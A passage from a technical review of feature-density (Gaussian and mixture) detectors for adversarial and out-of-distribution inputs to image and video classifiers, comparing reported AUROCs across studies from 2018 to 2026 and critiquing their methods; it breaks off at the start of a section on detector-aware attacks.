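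Ren and colleagues did not test attacked images. Fort (2022) attacked the OOD score in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*. He changed each pixel value in 128 CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255 so that a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100 would score them as in-distribution. The AUROC fell from 98.0% to 41.3% for the plain distance, from 97.1% to 71.8% for the relative distance and from 94.3% to 27.5% for softmax confidence. The relative distance was harder to manipulate, possibly because an attacker has fewer directions to exploit.

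That advantage depended on the setup. Fort's attack changed pictures already enlarged to 384 by 384 pixels. When it could change only the original 32 by 32 pixels, the plain distance kept an AUROC of 93.1% and the relative one 90.1%. With SVHN as the OOD set, both fell below 50%. These tests also leave open the main question of how well the relative distance detects ordinary adversarial examples, because Fort's pictures were OOD from the start and he altered them to fool the detector, not the classifier.

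### Ordinary mistakes and attacks

If log p(f) itself reveals attacks, a mixture fitted without labels should detect them too, and it may also flag the classifier's mistakes on clean images. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted one GMM with diagonal covariances and up to 1,000 components to the penultimate features of all classes together. Unlike a single Gaussian, such a mixture can have low density in the gaps between classes.

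On CIFAR-100, test images that the network misclassified tended to have lower feature densities under the GMM than those it got right. PixelCNN, a density model of the pixels, barely separated the two groups, and two feature-density models more flexible than the GMM also did worse than it. But softmax-based scores were already good at this task, matching the GMM on a Wide ResNet and beating it on a DenseNet, so the density had no clear advantage for ordinary mistakes.

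Under FGSM and BIM, the GMM's AUROC ranged from 76% to 100%, depending on the network and the attack, while the softmax-based scores were unreliable. The GMM did about as well as the class-conditional scores of Lee and colleagues and of Zheng and Hong. When the network was trained on only 100 labelled images per class, the GMM did better than both against the weaker attacks. These results support Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding with a different kind of density.

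The DenseNet result also suggests that the density can fall without features moving far past a cluster. Shao and colleagues ended that network's feature extractor with a tanh function, which keeps every feature between −1 and 1, so features could still leave the clusters but could not grow without bound.

Shao and colleagues also tried to correct mistakes by moving an image's features towards higher density before classifying them. This fixed some errors but caused others. It raised the DenseNet's test accuracy only from 72.7% to 73.4%, and the Wide ResNet's hardly at all. The small gain makes sense, since log p(f) measures how common the features are, not which class they belong to.

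## The 2019 experiments on images and video

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested only tied covariances. A year earlier, Ahuja and colleagues at Intel Labs had compared Gaussians with tied covariances, Gaussians with separate covariances, and GMMs. They concluded that a closer-fitting density detects attacked and OOD inputs better, by "up to 12 percentage points". They also reported that the densities still worked in a video test where softmax confidence failed completely.

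### Three image networks

For MNIST, the team trained a small network with two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, then a hidden layer of 128 features and ten logits. For CIFAR-10, they used two publicly available networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet (whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers). They modelled the logits, the 128 features and the second pooling layer of the MNIST network, and the outputs of the last three blocks of layers in each of the other two. They fitted the densities to training images and calculated all results on test images.

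They first checked that the densities could classify images. On the ResNet, separate Gaussians classified 90.5% of test images correctly at every layer, slightly more than softmax (89.1%). On the DenseNet, the three densities scored between 88.7% and 90.3%, compared with 89.1% for softmax. On MNIST, GMMs fitted to the logits reached 98.9% and softmax 99.0%. Apart from the weak GMM result on the MNIST pooling layer, the choice of density made little difference to classification.

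It made more difference to detection. The only attack on images was FGSM, with a step of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a step of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, whereas Lu and colleagues changed each pixel by at most one level. These are the AUROCs for telling clean images from attacked ones, in percent:

| Network and layer | Tied | Separate | GMM |
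|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logits | 84.4 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| MNIST, hidden layer | 66.8 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| MNIST, pooling layer | 62.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| ResNet, last block | 87.9 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| ResNet, second-to-last block | 91.8 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| ResNet, third-to-last block | 91.8 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| DenseNet, last block | 83.6 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| DenseNet, second-to-last block | 90.3 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
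| DenseNet, third-to-last block | 80.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Separate Gaussians beat tied ones in all nine rows, by 7.1 points on average. Much of that gain comes from the MNIST network's two inner layers. The average gain is 2.3 points over the six CIFAR-10 rows and 0.1 at the ResNet's inner blocks. With 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images, an AUROC near 92% has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of test images alone, so a gain of 0.1 is too small to distinguish from chance. Retraining each network could well change the results by more than 0.2 points, but the tables have no error bars and don't show that variation.

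The rows for the two inner ResNet layers are nearly identical. For tied and separate Gaussians, all twelve pairs of AUROC and AUPR figures, covering the attack and both OOD sets, match to the last printed digit. Only the GMM figures differ, by at most 0.4 points, and different random starting points for EM could produce a difference of about that size. Two different layers are unlikely to give such similar results, so the team may have scored one layer twice or copied a row by mistake.

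GMMs were no better overall than separate Gaussians. In 27 AUROC comparisons, including the OOD tests, each method scored higher in 11, and they scored the same in 5. GMMs did a little better on FGSM, where they scored higher in six of nine comparisons, though never by more than 2.9 points. Their worst result was on LSUN (photographs of rooms and other scenes), where they scored 75.3% at one ResNet layer while tied Gaussians scored 84.3%. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a mixture has too many parameters to estimate well from the available images.

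At the DenseNet's third-to-last block, the GMM and separate-Gaussian results are identical in every test, probably because BIC chose a single component for each class, which makes the two models equivalent. As calculated earlier, BIC's penalty for a second component is very large when there are hundreds of features.

### Where the 12 points come from

The "12 percentage points" in the abstract are an average over nine tests at the layer furthest from the output. The tests used one attack (FGSM) and two OOD sets on each of three networks. Changing from tied to separate Gaussians raised AUPR by 0.4 to 32.8 points, with an average of 12.1. The average gain in the three FGSM tests was 7.0 points, so most of the overall gain came from OOD images. The abstract gives the same 12 points for AUROC, but the largest average gain in AUROC was 9.0.

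The AUPR figures are also hard to average because the ratio of clean to unusual images seems to have varied between tests. For the DenseNet on LSUN, one AUROC of 78.2% comes with an AUPR of 37.2%, but with equal numbers of clean and unusual images, the AUPR would have to be at least 62%. On the attacked MNIST digits, tied Gaussians have an AUROC of 62.6% and an AUPR of 86.1%, but with equal numbers, the AUPR could not exceed 79%. Unless the tables contain mistakes, the groups must have been unequal, in opposite directions for the two datasets. The study doesn't give their sizes.

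### What the image tests leave out

For detection, the image tables compare the densities only with each other. Softmax appears only in the classification results, so the image experiments can't support the claim that a density detects attacks better than softmax confidence.

The study also doesn't report how often FGSM fooled the three networks. If the networks still classified many attacked images correctly, a detector could reach a high AUROC by detecting harmless pixel changes. A control with random noise of the same size, like the one Miller and colleagues used, would have helped show whether the detector was responding to successful attacks or to any change in the pixels.

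The tied Gaussians in this comparison lack the preprocessing and the trained combination of layers in Lee and colleagues' detector. Their absence makes the comparison a cleaner test of the covariance assumption, but weak evidence of which complete detector is better. Using the complete method with tied Gaussians, Kamoi and Kobayashi measured an AUROC of 99.9% for FGSM on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, while the best density in the 2019 study reached 92.7% on its DenseNet. The attack strength may have differed, and the complete method was trained on attacked examples. Still, the preprocessing and layer combination probably matter more for this attack than the type of covariance.

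In their 2020 follow-up, Ndiour and colleagues added the missing softmax baseline, but only for OOD images. On CIFAR-10, softmax had AUROCs of 93.4% with SVHN as the OOD set and 94.0% with LSUN, and separate Gaussians at the middle of the three layers scored lower on both. On CIFAR-100 with SVHN as the OOD set, softmax scored 74.3%, while separate Gaussians scored between 81.1% and 92.8% depending on the layer.

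The follow-up also weakens the 2019 finding that separate covariances help most far from the output. Averaged over six tests, separate Gaussians beat tied ones by 2.6 points at the layer closest to the output and by 5.4 at the second closest, but did 0.2 points worse at the third. This is not a strict replication, because the networks were different and the separate Gaussians, unlike the tied ones, used PCA. But if a tied covariance always fit inner layers poorly, separate covariances should still have helped at the third layer.

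### A border around every video frame

The team then moved to UCF101, a collection of short videos of people doing things such as archery or playing the cello. It has 13,320 clips in 101 classes, averaging about 7 seconds each (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, *UCF101*, 2012).

The classifier was a 3D ResNet-101, whose filters extend over time as well as over the height and width of the picture. Hara, Kataoka and Satoh (2017), in *Can Spatiotemporal 3D CNNs Retrace the History of 2D CNNs and ImageNet?*, designed it to take 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels at a time. UCF101 is too small to train such a network from scratch. Even their much shallower ResNet-18 reached only 42.4% accuracy that way, while the ResNet-101 reached 88.9% after pretraining on Kinetics, a set of over 300,000 videos. The Intel team's network reached 84.1%, so it was presumably pretrained too, though they don't mention it.

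The attack came from Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*. It leaves the video itself alone and adds a thin coloured border around it. The attacker makes the border as follows:

1. Start with a border of random colours.
2. Put this border around every frame of a small batch of training videos.
3. Compute how the classifier's loss responds to each border pixel, and change the border so that the loss rises.
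4. Repeat with new batches until the loss stops rising.

The finished border works on any video, so the attacker only has to paste it on. A four-pixel border around a 112-by-112 frame makes up 13% of the enlarged picture and can have any colours, so it is plainly visible. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use it to get forbidden videos past a website's filter, where a coloured edge doesn't matter as long as the content stays intact.

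Żołna and colleagues tested the attack on UCF101 with a related network. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 65.8% with a one-pixel border and to 2.1% with a four-pixel one. The drop came from the border's colours, since accuracy was still 84.6% with a black four-pixel border and 79.7% with a randomly coloured one.

Ahuja's team used the four-pixel version. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 4.2% under a white-box attack, where the attacker knew the action classifier completely, and to 63.1% under a black-box attack, where the attacker knew nothing about the classifier. Neither attack took the densities into account, so both are detector-unaware.

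The researchers fitted the densities to the 101 logits and to the penultimate features. These are the AUROCs, in percent:

| Score | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 12.0 | 72.7 |
| Logits, tied | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Logits, separate | 99.4 | 90.8 |
| Logits, GMM | 97.6 | 86.6 |
| Penultimate features, tied | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Penultimate features, separate | 92.3 | 86.9 |
| Penultimate features, GMM | 91.3 | 86.4 |

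The study gives no detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, but they can be estimated roughly from the AUROC. If clean and attacked scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.4% would correspond to detecting about 97% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, an AUROC of 92% to about 63%, and an AUROC of 83.2% to about 39%.

Under the white-box attack, separate class covariances scored 16 points higher than a tied one at the logits, but less than one point higher at the penultimate features. The team argues that the tied assumption holds best at the output, which implies the opposite result. The larger gain at the logits may arise because a border usually causes the network to assign most videos to the same wrong class. If that class's logits normally vary less than average, a tied covariance overestimates their spread, so the score misses many attacked videos that it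 would detect with the class's own covariance.

### Reading an AUROC of 12%

The 12.0% for softmax confidence means the network was usually more confident in its wrong answers on attacked videos than in its mostly right answers on clean ones. Trusting its most confident predictions would have been worse than picking predictions at random.

Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 88.0%, better than the tied Gaussians on the logits. But a defender would have to know in advance which kind of attacker to expect, because the reversed score would have an AUROC of only 27.3% on the black-box attack, where attacked videos tended to get lower confidence than clean ones. On ordinary videos, it would also flag the predictions the network is most confident in, which are usually correct.

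In later work on video, whether high or low confidence would be a warning sign depended on the attack. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, ran four attacks on four networks trained on Kinetics. Under a video version of PGD, the networks gave their wrong answers an average probability of 0.92 to 0.99. Under an attack that makes the colours flicker, the averages were between 0.06 and 0.39.

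A score that shuffles a video's frames and measures how much the predicted probabilities change had the same problem. Against the PGD attack, its AUROC was 98.8% on one network and 21.1% on another. A defender who used the first network to decide whether high or low scores indicate an attack would have made the wrong choice for the second.

A Gaussian density falls equally on both sides of its mean, so the score works without specifying whether unusual values will be too high or too low. Suppose the top logit of clean archery videos has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. An attacked video with a top logit of 20 is 4 standard deviations from the mean, a squared distance of 16, and a blurry video with a top logit of 6 is 3 away, a squared distance of 9. The Gaussian score flags both, whereas softmax confidence would normally rank the attacked video as the safest of all.

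This also explains how softmax confidence and the densities in the top rows of the table can disagree so badly even though both use only the 101 logits. The 99.4% therefore does not depend on inner layers, and the network's output already contained the evidence of the white-box attack.

### Did the densities detect attacks or borders?

Every attacked video had a border and no clean video did. Any score that reacts to borders would therefore do well in this test, even if it reacted just as strongly to harmless borders. Films often have black bars, and the black border in the experiment by Żołna and colleagues barely lowered accuracy. Ahuja's team didn't report the density scores of videos with a black or random border, so we can't tell how many false alarms such videos would cause.

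*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that measured how the probabilities from several deepfake classifiers shifted. JPEG compression, which most online images go through, made clean images produce the same pattern of shifts as attacked ones.

In the black-box test, 63.1% of the attacked videos still got the right label. Given the reported accuracies, an uncertainty score that ranked every wrongly classified video below every correctly classified one, with random order within each group, would have an AUROC for detecting attacked videos of 60.5% on the black-box attack and 90.0% on the white-box one. Both softmax confidence and the densities score above 60.5% in the black-box test, so they must respond to the border even on some videos that were still classified correctly. This helps detect attacks, but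 it is a flaw in a measure of whether to trust the label.

The test also included few attacks. Each attack uses the same border for every video, so the test may have involved thousands of attacked videos but only two borders, one for each type of attacker. Another run of the attack could produce a border that favours a different class, and the densities might perform better or worse on it. The study has no repeated runs to measure this variation.

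### Few videos per class

There was also little data for fitting the densities. According to *PAT* (2021), which trains a separate network to detect attacked videos, the first standard split of UCF101 has 9,537 training videos, or about 94 per class, and 3,783 test videos. A separate covariance matrix for each class needs at least 102 examples of that class to be invertible if the features are the 101 logits. It needs many more if they come from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-101, which normally has 2,048 features.

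The team may have avoided the problem by using PCA or by cutting each video into several clips. A 7-second video at 25 frames per second yields about 11 clips of 16 frames, or roughly 1,000 clips per class. But clips from the same video look much alike, and the videos are not independent. Soomro and colleagues explain that each class consists of 25 groups of four to seven videos, and that videos in the same group share features such as the background or the actors. A covariance matrix estimated from so few scenes may describe those scenes better than the activity.

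The clean videos used for testing should therefore be different from those used for fitting. The image experiments use different data for fitting and testing, but the description of the video experiment doesn't specify which videos supplied the clean scores. If training videos were among them, the separate Gaussians and GMMs would look better than they are, because flexible densities fit their own training data too closely. Ahuja and colleagues recognise the shortage of data and propose fitting densities to a larger collection, such as Kinetics, and then adjusting them to the smaller one.

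### No direct replication

Nobody seems to have published a replication of either experiment. The detector of Zhang and colleagues comes close, since it also uses separate covariances and one of its examples uses attacked digits. But it omits the log-determinant and first compresses the features with a random projection, so its results would not show whether the 2019 figures hold.

*USAD* (2026) also uses UCF101 videos, but its attack changes frames directly instead of adding a border. It also uses a different kind of detector, which tests whether a set of 40 frames from an attacked video differs statistically from a set from clean videos. The experiment covers 65 videos from two classes.

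The method has been used more to detect faulty products than to detect adversarial attacks. Anomalib, an open-source library for anomaly detection, cites the 2019 paper for its *DFM* model. DFM applies PCA and a single Gaussian to the features of normal images, without dividing them into classes, and by default scores new images by reconstruction error instead of likelihood. Ndiour, Ahuja and colleagues later released code, *Anomaly Detection using Feature Reconstruction Error from Deep Features*, that also relies on reconstruction error. It runs on MVTec, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials with and without defects, and does not include the experiments with FGSM or adversarial borders.

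## Results with other attacks, networks and scores

Ahuja and colleagues attacked their image networks only with FGSM. A year earlier, Lee and colleagues had tested their detector on FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW, and researchers still used it as a baseline in 2026. Much of the evidence on detector-unaware attacks therefore comes from this detector, but that evidence covers only models with tied covariances.

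### Four attacks on six classifiers

Lee and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They used their full detector, with input preprocessing and a logistic regression that combined scores from the end of every block of layers, and tested it on the 90% of the test images that the regression had not learned from. These are the AUROCs, in percent, when the regression had learned from the same attack:

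| Network and data | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 83.4 | 87.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 77.6 | 87.1 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.1 | 97.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 99.6 | 97.2 | 95.7 | 92.2 |

FGSM was the easiest attack to detect on every network, so testing only on FGSM overstates how well the method detects attacks in general. Kamoi and Kobayashi later got similar figures with the same method. The largest difference on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet was for CW, where they measured 84.9% instead of 87.3%.

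The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of CW images detected on the CIFAR-10 ResNet at a 5% false-positive rate, but the results list the same figure as the AUROC, so the introduction probably mislabels it. If clean and attacked scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95.8% would mean catching about 79% of the attacked images at that false-positive rate. The AUROC of 87.3% for CW on the DenseNet would mean catching about 49%, and the 77.6% for DeepFool on CIFAR-100 about 28%.

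The attacks also differed in size. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.21 for FGSM, 0.22 for BIM, 0.30 for DeepFool and 0.05 for CW. DeepFool's images were the hardest to detect, even though its figure is the highest. The largest change is a poor measure of how much an attack disturbs the whole picture, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, while DeepFool minimises the Euclidean distance and can change a few pixels a lot and the others hardly at all.

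Lee and colleagues don't state the scale of these numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then 0.21 is about 54 of the 255 brightness levels, an easily visible change. Many researchers first standardise the pixels, which for CIFAR-10 involves dividing by roughly 0.25. On that scale, 0.21 is about 13 levels. Either way, these FGSM images differ more from the originals than images in recent tests that allow changes of 1 to 8 levels.

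FGSM also failed on many images. The attacked DenseNet still classified 20% of the CIFAR-10 images and 56% of the SVHN images correctly, whereas BIM brought accuracy below 1% on both. A score that depended only on whether the network's label was correct would distinguish clean from FGSM images on SVHN with an AUROC of about 70%. The detector reached 99.9%, so it must have flagged many images that the network still classified correctly, unless the researchers left the failed attacks out of the test, which they don't mention doing. Since the detector was trained on noisy images, it should at least have learned to ignore random noise.

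### Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality

Lee and colleagues compared their detector with two others. One combined Feinman and colleagues' kernel density with softmax confidence. The other used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which a different group had introduced shortly before. LID measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If r_1, …, r_k are the distances from a picture's features to its k nearest neighbours among clean pictures, with r_k the largest, then

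LID = −1 / [ (1/k) · sum of log(r_i/r_k) ]

If four neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of each distance divided by the largest average −0.59, so the LID is 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.08 and the LID is 12.5. In the second case, no neighbour is close to the picture and several are at nearly the same distance, which is typical of points scattered in many dimensions. The formula uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying all the features by ten doesn't change the LID.

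Averaging over the six classifiers gives these AUROCs, in percent. The lower half shows what happened when the regression learned from FGSM alone.

| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with softmax confidence | 83.4 | 79.5 | 68.6 |
| LID | 96.1 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| Tied Gaussians | 98.6 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Kernel density with softmax confidence, FGSM only | 46.9 | 72.8 | 65.4 |
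| LID, FGSM only | 81.9 | 70.5 | 76.3 |
| Tied Gaussians, FGSM only | 97.9 | 80.8 | 90.4 |

When the training and test attacks matched, the Gaussians beat LID in 23 of 24 comparisons, including those with FGSM. The exception was DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where LID scored 85.1%. Lee and colleagues credit the Mahalanobis distance for the lead, since the other two scores use Euclidean distances. This fits the finding that low-variance directions help to detect attacks, because a Euclidean distance gives those directions almost no weight. But they ran the rival detectors themselves, and only their own detector had input preprocessing, so part of the lead may come from that step.

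### Training on one attack and testing on another

A defender rarely knows which attack to train for, so the lower half of the table is closer to real use. Switching to FGSM training lowered the AUROC by an average of 3 points for the Gaussians and 11 points for LID. For the Gaussians, 15 of the 18 changes were smaller than 3.5 points.

Two drops were much larger than the average, both for DeepFool on a ResNet. The AUROC fell from 91.6% to 78.1% on CIFAR-10, as mentioned earlier, and from 95.7% to 72.2% on SVHN. FGSM changes the whole image, while DeepFool stops just across a decision boundary, so the best layers for detecting the two attacks may differ. If so, the regression would give most of its weight to layers that detect DeepFool poorly. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the result for DeepFool didn't change.

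After training on FGSM, the detector that included softmax confidence failed in a different way, usually scoring BIM images as safer than clean ones. Its AUROC for BIM was 3.1% on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and 16.2% on the ResNet. Kamoi and Kobayashi saw the same reversal when they added a softmax-based score to their regression. This is a practical reason not to add softmax confidence to a trained detector, even if doing so improves the results on known attacks.

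The Gaussian detector trained on FGSM was also tested on OOD images. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN as the OOD set, it scored 95.5%, compared with 99.1% after training on OOD examples. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet with LSUN, it scored 82.3%, compared with 98.2% after training on OOD examples. Attacked images can therefore replace OOD examples for training in some cases, but a defender wouldn't know in advance in which cases.

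### A 2026 benchmark with more attacks

*Provable Adversarial Detection* uses Lee and colleagues' detector as a baseline for a new method. The method makes a second version of each picture by rounding every pixel value up or down to a prime number, with a secret key setting the direction. It then compares the picture's neighbours in the network's feature space with its neighbours among the rounded pictures, because an attack is expected to change the two neighbourhoods differently. Six measures of the mismatch go into a support vector machine, a classifier trained on labelled examples.

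The tests use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measure accuracy, the share of clean and attacked images that a detector labels correctly. This table gives the accuracy in percent for eight of the 13 attacks. Feature squeezing compares the network's predictions before and after simplifying the image, for example by reducing the number of colours.

| Attack | Tied Gaussians | Feature squeezing | New method |
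|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 91.3 | 74.4 | 97.8 |
| Square (uses no gradients) | 89.2 | 88.5 | 97.6 |
| Patch (alters one area of the picture) | 86.4 | 67.8 | 98.0 |
| FGSM | 73.8 | 60.9 | 98.0 |
| CW | 73.6 | 86.0 | 97.0 |
| AutoAttack | 68.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| Universal (the same change for every picture) | 66.4 | 53.7 | 97.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 49.8 | 51.7 | 85.7 |

Across all 13 attacks, the Gaussians averaged 69%, feature squeezing 67% and the new method 96%. On four attacks, including blur and rotation, the Gaussians and the three other baselines in this comparison scored between 48% and 53%, which is about what guessing would score if half the test images were attacked.

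These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. FGSM was the easiest attack to detect in the 2018 tests, with an AUROC of 99.9%, but here the same kind of detector labels only 73.8% of the images correctly. The gap is smaller for PGD. Borji's Mahalanobis detector caught 98% of PGD images at a 5% false-positive rate, which would be 96.5% accuracy on a balanced test, compared with 91.3% here. The FGSM images may have been much closer to the originals than in 2018, or the baseline may have learned its layer weights from a different attack. The accuracies alone don't show whether the score is weak or the threshold is badly placed.

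The results on a Vision Transformer point to a threshold problem. The benchmark reports the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged images that were attacked) and the detection rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On the transformer, the Gaussian baseline's F1 was between 0.65 and 0.67 on all six attacks tested. If half the images are attacked, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The baseline probably flagged nearly every image too, because a detector that could tell clean and attacked images apart would be unlikely to score so similarly on all six attacks. If so, its threshold was useless, but the F1 scores don't show whether it ranked attacked images as more uncertain than clean ones.

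On the ResNet-18, the Gaussians' F1 ranged from 0.91 for PGD to 0.31 for AdvAD, a 2024 attack designed to make invisible changes. An independent baseline, the Multiple Perturbation Detector from 2023, scored at least 0.89 against all six attacks on both networks and beat the Gaussians every time. It led by only one point on the Square attack but by 60 points on AdvAD. The comparison between these two baselines deserves more trust than the one with the new method, because the team that ran it had no stake in either baseline.

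### Testing a batch of images

A detector that scores one image at a time has little to work with when an attack barely moves the features. *USAD* avoids this limit by testing a whole batch of recent inputs against a reference set of clean ones. It uses the classifier's penultimate features but doesn't fit a density. Its first statistic, the variance discrepancy, compares how widely the features of the two sets spread:

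V = 1 − average similarity between pairs of images in the set

The similarity between two feature vectors is a Gaussian function of their distance, equal to 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If the average similarity is 0.8 in the reference set and 0.6 in the batch, the spreads are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the statistic is (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04. A second statistic compares how the features change when random noise is added to each image many times.

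The detector sets its threshold with a permutation test. It pools the batch with the reference set, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. It flags the batch if the original statistic exceeds 95% of these values. The false-alarm rate is then at most 5% for clean batches from the same source as the reference set, whatever the shape of the feature distribution.

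On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the variance discrepancy flagged every batch of ten images attacked by PGD with changes of at most 4/255. A test that mainly compares the features' average positions flagged 29% of such batches, and 83% of batches of 50 images. This is further evidence that attacks alter the spread of the features, which a Gaussian's covariance matrix also describes.

Detection became harder when attackers sent only some of the images. These are the percentages of 50-image batches flagged:

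| Share of clean images in the batch | Variance discrepancy | Both statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 99.8 | 90 |
| 80% | 77.8 | 35 |
| 100% (false alarms) | 6.0 | 3.8 |

Adding the second statistic more than halved the detection rate at 80% clean images. The second statistic helps mainly against attackers who know about the test.

*USAD* doesn't compare these results with detectors that score single images, but a rough calculation suggests that such detectors could do similarly well. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 5% and flags a batch of 50 when it flags at least six of the images, it would wrongly flag about 4% of clean batches. When ten of the 50 images are attacked, it would flag practically every batch if it catches 98% of attacked images, as Borji's did with PGD, and about 76% of batches if it catches only half. This assumes that false positives are independent,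 and Borji's attack may have been stronger than the one in the batch test. Still, the high detection rates for batches could come largely from the number of images, not from a better measure of uncertainty.

A batch test also can't show which images to distrust. It responds to harmless changes too, as the *USAD* paper acknowledges. For example, a batch of 50 truck pictures would probably have a smaller spread than a reference set with all ten classes.

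### Separate covariances since 2019

The 2018 and 2026 benchmarks above used only tied Gaussians, so they don't show whether separate covariances help against DeepFool, CW or newer attacks. Zheng and Hong's GMMs scored 88% on DeepFool, and Shao and colleagues included BIM in their GMM tests. But neither study compared tied Gaussians, separate Gaussians and mixtures on the same layers, as the 2019 study did for FGSM.

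Zhang and colleagues revived separate covariances in 2026. They object that a common covariance matrix ignores differences between classes, while fitting each class alone wastes what the classes have in common. Their compromise multiplies a shared matrix by a class-specific one, entry by entry:

Σ_c(i, j) = Θ(i, j) · Γ_c(i, j)

The diagonal entries of Θ are 1, so each class keeps its own variances. A penalty pushes the other entries towards zero. When it sets Θ(i, j) to zero, the covariance between features i and j becomes zero in every class, which greatly reduces the number of parameters. Otherwise, each class can still have its own covariance between those features. Shrinkage towards a tied matrix, by contrast, pulls the classes' variances together as well as their covariances.

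Zhang and colleagues also protect the fit against bad training data. Ordinary estimates of the mean and variance use every picture, so a few mislabelled ones can make a class look much more varied than it is. Suppose four pictures labelled as trucks have the feature values 1, 2, 3 and 30, and the last one is really a ship. The mean is 9 and the variance is 147.5, so a new picture at 10 has a squared distance of less than 0.01 and looks like a typical truck. Zhang and colleagues instead use the minimum covariance determinant, which fits the Gaussian to the subset of pictures whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. With subsets of three, it picks 1, 2 and 3. The mean is then 2 and the variance is 0.67, so the new picture has a squared distance of 96.

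With many features, trying every subset is impossible, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the means and covariances from the current subset and replacing that subset with the pictures that have the smallest Mahalanobis distances. A second version discards single feature values instead of whole pictures. Both versions can discard data from rare but genuine pictures, such as a truck seen from above, and then similar clean pictures would cause more false alarms. The method also learns its final decision from labelled scores, so it still needs examples of the inputs it should detect.

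### Confidence after adversarial training

The classifiers discussed so far in this section had ordinary training. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples, makes a network harder to fool. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many adversarial training methods under the same conditions and found that they often don't make softmax confidence trustworthy. Several methods raised accuracy under attack, but their uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

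They studied classifiers that may decline to answer when they are uncertain. Their main measure, AUGRC (the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve), is the share of all images that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong, averaged from accepting nothing to accepting everything, so lower is better. Suppose one network gets half the attacked images wrong but is less certain about every mistake than about any right answer. It makes no mistakes until it has accepted half the images, so its AUGRC is 0.125. If another network gets only 40% wrong, but its certainty is unrelated to whether it is right, its AUGRC is 0.2. The first network is safer for a user who can turn to a person in doubtful cases, even though it is less accurate.

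Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that targets this problem. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_c for each class instead of logits. The probability of class c is α_c/S, where α_c = e_c + 1 and S is the sum of all the α values. For example, evidence of (9, 0, 0) gives α values of (10, 1, 1), so S is 12 and the top probability is 0.83.

During training, PGD repeatedly searches for the small pixel change that most shifts the logarithms of the α values, even if the label stays the same. The network then learns to classify the clean image correctly and keep those logarithms stable. If no logarithm moves by more than ρ, each class probability changes by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.9 can't fall below about 0.74. Training makes large shifts less common but doesn't guarantee that the network will stay within such a limit under a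 new attack.

On CIFAR-10, with a Wide ResNet and AutoAttack, Sournac and colleagues report a better balance between accuracy and AUGRC than earlier methods. This suggests that training directly for an output-based score can improve it. But they accept or reject images by the entropy of the class probabilities, which ignores S. The α values (10, 1, 1) and (100, 10, 10) give the same probabilities and entropy, although the second set represents far more evidence. Softmax has the same limitation, because multiplying every α by ten is equivalent to adding a constant to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

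A feature density could in principle provide the missing information, but adversarial training may make attacks harder to detect this way. A network that learns to keep its outputs stable will probably keep its features more stable too, so an attacked image's features would stay closer to those of clean images. Sournac and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that scores based on distances between features can become unreliable under attack. The detection rates for ordinarily trained networks therefore may not hold for adversarially trained ones, even when the attacker ignores the detector.

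## Attackers who know about the score

Most of the detection rates reported so far were measured against attacks that ignored the detector. The method's main limitation is that an attacker who knows about the detector can attack the score with the same methods they use on the classifier, because the log-likelihood is a differentiable function of the pixels.

### The score has a gradient too

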